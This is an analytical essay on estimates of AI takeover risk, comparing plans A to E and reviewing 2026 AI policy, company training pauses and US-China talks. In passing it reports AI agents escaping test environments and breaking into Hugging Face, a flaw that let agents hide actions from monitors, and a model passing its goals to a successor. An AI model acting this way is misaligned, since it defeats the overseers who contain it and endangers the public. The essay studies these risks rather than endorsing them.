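Prevention does not explain every failed prediction. Before the year 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that might have misread the new date, and little went wrong. The repairs may have been the reason, but countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. No one can observe what would happen without AI safety measures, but the measures can still produce evidence about the danger. If an audit catches a model secretly trying to copy itself to outside computers, the danger was probably real. If years of strict audits find nothing, the danger was probably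 smaller than people feared, or the auditors are checking for the wrong things.

Survival alone would be weak evidence for a low risk estimate over a higher one. A 10% risk implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, and a 1% risk implies a 99% chance, so survival would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

### Questions to ask about a stated probability

In September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from the same month, reported figures of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Seven questions help readers interpret such figures.

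1. Which outcome does the figure cover? All three men were talking about extinction, so their estimates of catastrophe in the wider sense may be higher.
2. By when? Hubinger meant the next ten years. The newspaper's own summary changed this to "this decade", which is less than half as long. The Czech article gives no date for the other two.
3. Does the figure take it for granted that somebody builds powerful AI? If so, it leaves out the chance that a ban or a technical obstacle prevents this.
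4. Does it average over everything people might do, or does it assume a particular response? Neither article makes this clear.
5. If it assumes "no effort" or "business as usual", what carries on anyway? Existing laws, ordinary product testing and the safety teams that companies already employ could each make a difference.
6. Which responses has the forecaster already counted? Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk, so his 10% probably includes some benefit from safety research. Lowering it because companies employ people like him would count that benefit twice.
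7. When did the forecaster make the estimate, and how have people responded since? The researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they couldn't take into account either the incident or the reaction to it.

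## How far do estimates fall when stronger measures are assumed?

Some forecasters have given separate estimates of the risk for different actions that governments and companies might take. Comparing one forecaster's estimates shows how much that person thinks a measure would help, without mixing in other people's views on how dangerous AI is. The most detailed sets of estimates come from a few researchers who think an unrestrained AI race would probably end in an AI takeover, but who expect partial measures to remove a good part of the risk.

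### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five plans, each needing less political will than the last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario about a verified slowdown.

| Plan | Who acts, and with how much time |
|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and gain about ten years for safety work |
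| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on alignment |
| D | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, with the other plans in between. The risk under Plan A is 68 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of about 91%. The odds of a takeover fall from 3:1 to about 1:13, a factor of about 40.

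Extra time is only part of the reason. In Plan A, developers also invest heavily in safety and let AI advance slowly under human control. In Plan C, the leading company hurries towards a "handoff", when it lets AI systems manage further AI development and safety research. The result may be "janky". In Plan D, the small team tries to get useful safety research from the company's AI and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. A government that gained ten years but let careless companies use them could not expect a risk as low as 7%.

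Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Someone choosing what to work on has to consider how likely a plan is and how much their work could improve it, as well as how safe it would be.

### What Lifland expects from each plan

Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, estimated the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under each of the scenario's plans, if attempted from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026) reports his figures in *What Is AI 2040?*. The risks below are 100% minus those figures. The plans' letters resemble Greenblatt's, but some of the plans differ. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over.

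| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Risk of takeover | Reduction from Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 1 year | 75% | None |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 15 points |
| C+ | The US buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | 1.5 years | 55% | 20 points |
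| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25 points |
| A | The US and China verify a slowdown and make AI research public | 6 years | 28% | 47 points |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

If Plan A would save every world that domestic regulation would save, the figures imply that out of 100 possible worlds, 25 survive even a race, domestic regulation saves another 20, 27 more survive only with Plan A's verified slowdown, and 28 are lost under either plan. People who set a high threshold for an effective intervention think domestic regulation would save almost no worlds beyond those that survive a race. Lifland thinks it would save about three quarters as many as the 27 that need the slowdown.

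This assumption may not hold in some worlds. If a slowdown collapsed after years of building data centres, the collapse could lead to a takeover that a short domestic delay would have avoided. Plan A would then save more than 27 extra worlds but lose a few that regulation would have saved.

Plan C's takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet Lifland thinks it removes 15 points of risk. In the earlier model, in which alignment might require anywhere from one month to 100 years, going from 12 months to 13 made a difference of only about 1 point. Lifland must therefore expect most of the benefit to come from how the leading company uses its time. Plan A's takeoff lasts four and a half years longer than Plan C+'s and removes another 27 points, or 6 points a year. An agreement that added those years without changing how companies used them might reduce risk much less.

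Lifland also estimates that stronger measures improve outcomes in worlds without a takeover. He gives a 10% chance of a "great future" under Plan D and 42% under Plan A. Among the worlds that avoid a takeover, 40% have a great future under Plan D and 58% under Plan A. The rest could include human dictatorships.

Lifland gave no figures for Plan S, the halt, though he ranks it below Plan A and above the other plans. His estimates therefore support going beyond partial measures, but they don't show how much more a coordinated halt would achieve.

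### A legal limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a strong domestic rule, a "safety-case" regime in which developers would have to show outside assessors that their plans are safe enough. This is an enforceable domestic limit on risk, so it counts as a partial measure.

The government would choose several assessors and give them as much access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's plans over some coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a legal limit. Assessors have to look ahead because a failure could be irreversible.

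A company could meet the limit by slowing down, using a less efficient kind of AI that people find easier to understand, monitoring its systems more closely, or withdrawing a model it caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. This flexibility is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers a well-run safety-case regime to a fixed cap on computing power for research. Such a cap also provides most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but the danger is greatest near the end.

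The example begins with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of irreversible takeover. With the safety-case regime, the risk falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project chose these numbers "for the sake of example", not as forecasts, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

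It then divides the 40% among three companies and gets an average of roughly 1% a month each. At full speed, the average would be about 2.5%. A lower monthly average doesn't guarantee a lower total, because a slower takeoff lasts longer. If three companies each impose a 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months, close to the length of a full-speed takeoff. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic measures could gain at most about a year without letting China overtake. If the regime stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30, the same 1% a month would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to average less than 0.6% a month.

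The 40% also depends on competent assessors and a government that listens to them. Companies already let outsiders assess some of their risks, but the AI Futures Project's example, an assessment by the evaluation group METR, contains none of the numerical estimates a legal limit would need. Companies would press assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use such a subjective rule to punish a company it disliked. The regime might also reward keeping risk low this month over slow research that makes later AI safer. A bad version could replace simpler rules that are harder to game.

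Lifland's 55% for Plan C+ is a useful comparison because it is his median across the ways the plan might be carried out. The AI Futures Project cites his figures for Plans C+ and D as evidence that a year of breathing room would help. The 15 points between 40% and 55% may partly reflect the difference between a good safety-case regime and the domestic regulation a government would typically achieve.

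### Three estimates for an international slowdown

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn against people under current racing conditions. Greenblatt's 7%, Kokotajlo's 15% and Lifland's 28% all concern a long international slowdown, but the highest is four times the lowest.

Some of the gap may be due to different assumptions about whether the deal holds. Lifland assumes only that governments attempt Plan A. He guesses that an international slowdown has a 35% to 40% chance of dissolving or losing much of its effect within five years. Suppose the chance is 37.5%, and a deal that fails leaves a 50% risk of takeover (an invented number). If r is the risk when the deal holds, then:

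0.375 × 50% + 0.625 × r = 28%

This makes r about 15%, the same as Kokotajlo's figure. If a failed deal left a 60% risk instead, r would be about 9%, close to Greenblatt's. The three may therefore agree more about alignment than one would infer from their numbers. Lifland's 28% includes the chance that the deal fails, so it is not residual risk in the sense defined earlier.

Whether to use 28% or a lower figure depends on the decision. A president deciding whether to propose the deal should include the chance that it collapses. Once the deal is in force, a negotiator deciding whether to strengthen the inspections would need separate figures for a deal that holds and one that doesn't.

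### Which measure removes more risk?

A weaker measure can prevent more catastrophes than a stronger one if it is much more likely to be adopted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments carry out Plan A, a 45% chance that the US adopts a safety-case regime without Plan A, and a 45% chance of neither. These chances are invented. Suppose also that the risks in the three cases are 15%, 40% and 75% respectively. These risk estimates come from different sources and don't all describe exactly the same outcome, but the example treats them as comparable for now.

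| Response | Share | Risk | Contribution to overall risk | Reduction compared with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points | 6 points |
| Safety-case regime | 45% | 40% | 18 points | 15.75 points |
| Neither | 45% | 75% | 33.75 points | None |
| Total | 100% | | 53.25 points | 21.75 points |

The overall risk falls by 22 percentage points, to about 53%. Plan A lowers the risk by 60 points where governments adopt it, while the safety-case regime lowers it by only 35. But the regime is four and a half times as likely, so it accounts for almost 16 of the 22 points.

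The result reverses, with Plan A removing more risk in total, whenever Plan A's share is more than 58% of the regime's (35 divided by 60). For example, with a 25% share for Plan A and 30% for the regime, Plan A removes 15 points and the regime 10.5, which leaves an overall risk of 49.5%.

Lifland's figures allow the same calculation without mixing sources. With risks of 28% under Plan A, 55% under domestic regulation and 75% in a race, the original shares give an overall risk of about 61%. Domestic regulation accounts for 9 points of the reduction from 75%, and Plan A for 4.7. The ranking is the same, but both measures reduce risk less than in the first version.

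These totals don't show where extra effort would reduce risk the most. In the first version, making Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of "neither", lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points. Doing the same for the safety-case regime lowers it by 0.35 points. A campaign for the regime therefore reduces risk more only if it can shift the probability at least 1.7 times as far as a campaign for Plan A could.

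The regime could also take the place of Plan A. Cappelen and colleagues similarly feared that safety measures might prevent the accidents that would lead to a ban. If the risk is 15% with Plan A, 40% with the regime and 75% with neither, the regime does more harm than good only if over 58% of the worlds that adopt it would otherwise have had Plan A, with the rest having neither. At 58%, the average risk without the regime would be about 40%, the same as with it.

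Someone who thinks the regime would lower the risk only from 75% to 70% should be much less willing to risk displacing Plan A, because the regime would then do more harm than good if that happened in just over 8% of cases. People who disagree about how much partial measures help can therefore disagree about whether to support them at all.

The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to help bring about an international deal. China might copy them, and American officials would gain experience they could use to design the deal. If one in ten of the worlds with a safety-case regime later moved to Plan A in time to get its full benefit, the overall risk in the example would fall by another 1.1 points.

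### Who made the estimates?

Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with three others. The 75% and 40% in the safety-case example come from the organisation that published the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, its staff had already been using the labels Plan A to Plan D among themselves. Sharing a framework makes the estimates easier to compare, but it also means the forecasters may have learned from the same arguments and from one another.

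All three sets of estimates include 75%. Greenblatt uses it for a world with almost no effort, Lifland for a race in which companies still spend a little on safety, and the AI Futures Project for a takeoff at full speed. Lifland therefore seems more pessimistic than Greenblatt about what a little effort would achieve. The repeated number might reflect a shared judgement, but the three estimates aren't independent findings.

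The 75% and 40% figures appear again in Gan's model, which doesn't independently support them either, because Gan calls both judgements and adjusts the model to reproduce them. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing and computing power held fixed, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He then works out how useful safety research must be for that to happen, which gives his multiplier of 0.36 for a year of research.

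Replacing the 40% in Gan's equation with Lifland's 55% changes that multiplier to about 0.56. The benefit of a year's research in Gan's model is therefore only as reliable as the 40%, which the AI Futures Project presented as an illustration. Gan's model also casts some doubt on applying the 40% to a legal limit on risk, since his simulated monthly limit lowered the leader's own risk only to 65%. But his limit works by slowing development, whereas the AI Futures Project also expects companies to switch to safer designs.

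Gan also varies the speed of AI progress, which affects the estimates for strong measures most. He doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36 and refits the model to the same 75% and 40%. The global risk then rises from 80% to 87% if both countries race, but from 7% to 26% if both pause for 24 months. All four of these risk estimates assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. A very low risk estimate under a strong measure can therefore depend on assumptions that hardly matter when nobody restrains AI.

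Some people outside the AI Futures Project's staff and co-authors also expect partial measures to reduce the risk substantially. Christiano expects realistic efforts to remove 70% of it. Experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected pragmatic efforts to remove nearly half, though the experts were considering smaller disasters. These estimates don't confirm any particular number.

Someone who thinks the baseline risk is far below 75% can't expect a safety-case regime to remove 35 points. If their baseline is 10%, cutting the risk by the same proportion lowers it to about 5%, a reduction of about 5 points. Dividing the odds by the same factor, 4.5, lowers it to about 2%, a reduction of about 8 points. A reader can accept the forecasters' view of how much a measure helps without accepting their view of how dangerous AI is, but must choose whether to apply the proportional reduction or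 the change in odds.

### Worlds that adopt a measure may be different

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates could mislead someone deciding whether to support a measure, because risk may differ between worlds with and without a deal for reasons unrelated to what the deal does.

Suppose half of all possible worlds are high-risk, with a 90% risk of catastrophe without a deal and 45% with one. The other half are low-risk, with a 30% risk without a deal and 15% with one. The deal halves the risk in every world, an average reduction of 30 percentage points. If governments adopt it in a quarter of worlds, its apparent benefit depends on which worlds those are.

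| Adoption | Risk in worlds with a deal | Risk in worlds without one | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of high-risk worlds, 10% of low-risk worlds | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| 25% of each | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 10% of high-risk worlds, 40% of low-risk worlds | 21% | 66% | 45 points |

These numbers are also invented. The first row might describe worlds where governments sign a deal because AI has frightened them. An incident much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face could persuade rivals to sign, but it would also be evidence that alignment is hard. The worlds with a deal would then be unusually dangerous, and comparing them with worlds without one would make the deal look half as useful as it is.

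The last row shows the opposite effect. Governments that can agree on a difficult treaty may also be better at catching mistakes, and companies that accept one may already be more careful. If so, the risk would have been lower even without the treaty, and the estimate credits the treaty with safety that came from their competence and care. Both effects could occur, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

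An overall estimate should use the figures from worlds that actually adopt the deal. In the first row, this gives an overall risk of 0.25 × 39% + 0.75 × 54%, or about 50%. But an official deciding whether to propose a deal needs to know how much it would change the risk in her own world. If she knew only that her world was equally likely to be of either kind, the change would be 30 percentage points in all three rows.

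This limits what the weighted example can show. Its overall estimate of 53% is correct only if 15%, 40% and 75% are the risks in worlds where people make each response. The reductions of 16 and 6 points are correct only if the responses themselves cause the gaps between those figures. Both conditions can hold if the response people make is unrelated to how dangerous their world otherwise is, but that is unlikely.

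This problem affects some published estimates more than others. Greenblatt sorts his plans by political will, so the difference between 75% and 7% includes whatever else changes when people take AI danger much more seriously. Lifland's figures come closer to measuring each plan's effect, because he supposes that somebody attempts each plan from the same date. But a reader, and perhaps Lifland, may still picture a more capable president attempting Plan A than running Plan D. Likewise, the 15 points that he thinks Plan C removes may partly reflect the kind of company that would give up some of its lead. The AI Futures Project's example makes the right comparison for judging a safety-case regime, the same takeoff with and without it, but the numbers are only illustrative.

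The date also matters because governments that respond to a late scare have less time to set up inspections or do safety research than governments that act early. So Lifland's figures for plans that begin in early 2029 would probably be too optimistic for an identical plan adopted in the last months before AI could take over.

Forecasters could reduce the problem by imagining a decision that nearly went the other way. Suppose Congress votes on a safety-case law in 2029, and the law passes only if one senator's train arrives on time. A forecaster could estimate the risk if the law passes, then if it fails. The technology, companies, warnings and quality of government would be the same in both cases, so the difference between the two estimates would be the effect she expects from the law.

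## How likely are partial and strong interventions?

An overall estimate needs a probability for each kind of response. The example in the last section used invented probabilities, and the events of 2026 help somewhat in choosing better ones. By December, the EU and several American states had laws on frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. The United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers, but neither country had agreed to slow AI down.

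| Measure | What it involves | Who can enforce it | Nearest level of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models must reduce severe risks and report incidents | European Commission | Domestic limits on risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | State attorney general | Disclosure and audits |
| White House Accord | Six companies promise internal checks and outside audits | Nobody | Disclosure and audits, but voluntary |
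| Company pauses | A company stops some training while it repairs its security | The company itself | Spending a lead on safety |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments exchange views and warn each other of incidents | Nobody | None yet |

### Laws and bills

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If it has serious concerns, it can make the developer fix the problem or withdraw the model from the European market.

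MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the size at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Withdrawing a model from the market can also come too late. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment was unreleased, so a power to withdraw products from sale would not have prevented the escape.

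New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with billions in revenue. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires safety audits. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) adds that California has set up a process for validating AI auditors. Even with plans, reports and audits, the company still decides what it trains and releases.

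On 2 December, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, and panelists were debating whether one should override the states' rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would be an enforceable domestic limit and, unlike the EU's power to withdraw products, it would apply to models before their release.

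The emergency power would depend on the judgement of the secretary, who serves the president. It also requires evidence that the danger is imminent. If MIRI is right that a misaligned system could behave well until it was able to win, such evidence might not appear until it was too late.

Some members of Congress want much more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. As described, the pause could end when the agency opened, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. It would also bind only American developers, and MIRI itself estimates that an American pause would gain about six months.

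### What Congress could pass

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November's elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two worries, and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may never have thought about extinction. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

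Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, which would mean 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A law that President Trump strongly opposed would probably have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029.

A moderate law has better prospects because technology companies want Congress to replace 50 state rulebooks with a national one, and might accept audits and incident reports in exchange. But that deal is getting harder to reach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, now wants the act to leave stricter state laws in force. She is also adding audits for recursive self-improvement, in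 which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues say that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. The stronger version is better for safety if it passes, but industry and Republicans have less reason to support it.

### Promises and pauses

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord isn't specifically about systems that far surpass people. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

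These are sensible precautions, and the outside auditor would be new for some companies. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick its own. The president called the approach "self-policing". The Accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

The pauses disrupted the companies' work more. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the halt to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

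OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October.

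Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

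OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, and the company spent much of that time on security. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of at least two months to work on alignment. Lifland's plan for domestic regulation lengthens the dangerous period by about half a year, which no current American law would do. So neither forecaster should credit the 2026 measures with the risk reductions he estimates for those plans. MIRI would count none of the measures as effective. Karnofsky's playbook is the most encouraging, since he expects flawed voluntary standards to produce the trained auditors and rules that a later law would need.

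### Did the incidents work as warnings?

Cappelen and colleagues hoped that accidents could be used to build support for a ban, while Sterri and Skjelbred expected people to treat a small accident as a glitch for engineers to fix. OpenAI patched the software and started again, which looks more like what Sterri and Skjelbred expected.

The incidents did change what company leaders were willing to say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked systems far outside their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (The Indian Express,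 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and employees of leading AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter.

The president changed his position much less. In June, before the break-in, he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before their release, and after the break-in he chose another voluntary scheme. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

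The incident's effect on Congress is harder to judge. It probably had little influence on the FRONTIER Act, because the sponsors introduced the bill only a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Trahan's tougher version and the proposed ban came later, as did a new House caucus on AI safety. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, and it plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on what to do. If a worse incident happens, Congress will be better prepared than it was for the first one.

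Suppose that before the summer somebody gave a verified slowdown agreement a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. They might think the company leaders' appeals and the new talks with China are twice as likely in a world heading for an agreement as in one that isn't, which doubles the odds. If they think the president's reaction is only half as likely in such a world, the estimate returns to 10%. Both factors are invented for illustration. A great deal can happen without changing the forecast much, and a serious scare that produces no strong law is some evidence about how governments will treat the next one.

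### From a year or two to 14 days

Amodei wants to slow AI progress rather than halt it. He thinks that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

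Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would follow. The next step already faces legal obstacles, because plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. An agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly is the kind of agreement antitrust law is meant to prevent. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination will need government support, so the president's attitude matters even for measures that companies would like to take themselves.

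On 30 November Amodei published a second *Pacing the Frontier* essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

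Anthropic also announced that it would, on its own, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

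He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that Anthropic's models will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step", so it may commit to more, but nothing it has promised to do alone would cause a year's delay.

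Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but disagrees with it on the main point. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have it resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

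Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. If a pause is infeasible, a strong intervention is less likely, but that doesn't show that weaker ones are enough.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks with China began formally on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

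Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi also urged Trump to work with him to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

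None of this limits what anyone may train, and neither side has offered inspections. A verified slowdown could still build on a channel for reporting incidents and a shared way of testing models. The two presidents will probably meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why a deal might be in both countries' interests

The usual argument for a low probability is that each country would rather win the race than share the result. The strength of this argument depends on who expects to win and how dangerous each country thinks the race is.

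Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning at 1, an enforced tie at 0.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that both governments think the United States has an 80% chance of winning if the race doesn't end in catastrophe, and that a deal would remove the risk of catastrophe. A deal that left some risk would be worth a little less than 0.5.

| Risk of catastrophe from a race | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Value of a deal to each |
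|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 37.5% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

China gains from a deal in every row. A country that expects to lose has good reason to want an enforced tie even if it thinks AI is almost safe. The United States gains only if its leaders put the risk above 37.5%, and a president who considers AI almost completely good presumably puts it much lower. In this example the main obstacle is American opinion about the danger, which warnings might change.

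China's public reaction to Amodei's proposed slowdown is weak evidence that it would reject a real tie. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The proposal would have preserved an American lead, because Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls so that China could not overtake. A better reason to doubt that China would accept a tie is that it may not expect to lose. If it gave itself a 60% chance of winning and put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, racing would be worth 0.57 to it and it would turn the deal down.

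Chips make an agreement both easier and harder to reach. Plan A relies on counting chips because few companies design or make them. The United States is already developing, for its own purposes, some of the systems and skills that treaty inspectors would need to trace them. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. In November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to get restricted chips into China.

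The same measures also give China reasons to distrust a deal. Members of both US parties want a permanent ban on selling it the most advanced chips, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes export controls as one of the large disputes the Shenzhen meeting left unresolved. China would be accepting parity with a country that was still trying to keep it behind. The chips it made for itself in response would also be harder for foreigners to count.

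It also helps that two American companies dominate the frontier, because rules for a handful of firms could slow most frontier development. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and he wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. That would make a domestic law more valuable as a first step, but Congress would have to believe that the United States could slow down without losing to China.

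### Stated probabilities

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, but its members recommend the plan anyway. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look*. Semafor's assessment of the plan's chances was not very different. It compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, and said that brave leadership is scarcer than AI chips.

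Even a 5% chance of a treaty requires some optimism, because an American president has to want a deal, China has to accept one, and the two countries have to make verification work before it is too late. If the three steps are equally likely, each given the ones before it, a 5% chance of all three implies about 37% for each, and a 20% chance implies about 58%. People whose estimates for the treaty differ by a factor of four may therefore disagree only modestly about each step.

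The probability also depends on how much time is left. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a deal is 5% a year in 2027 and 2028 and 15% a year under the next president. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If a deal after that date would come too late, the total chance is about 10%. If governments have until the end of 2032, it is about 53%. Someone who expects slower AI progress can therefore be far more hopeful about a treaty without thinking politicians are any more likely to agree to one in a given year.

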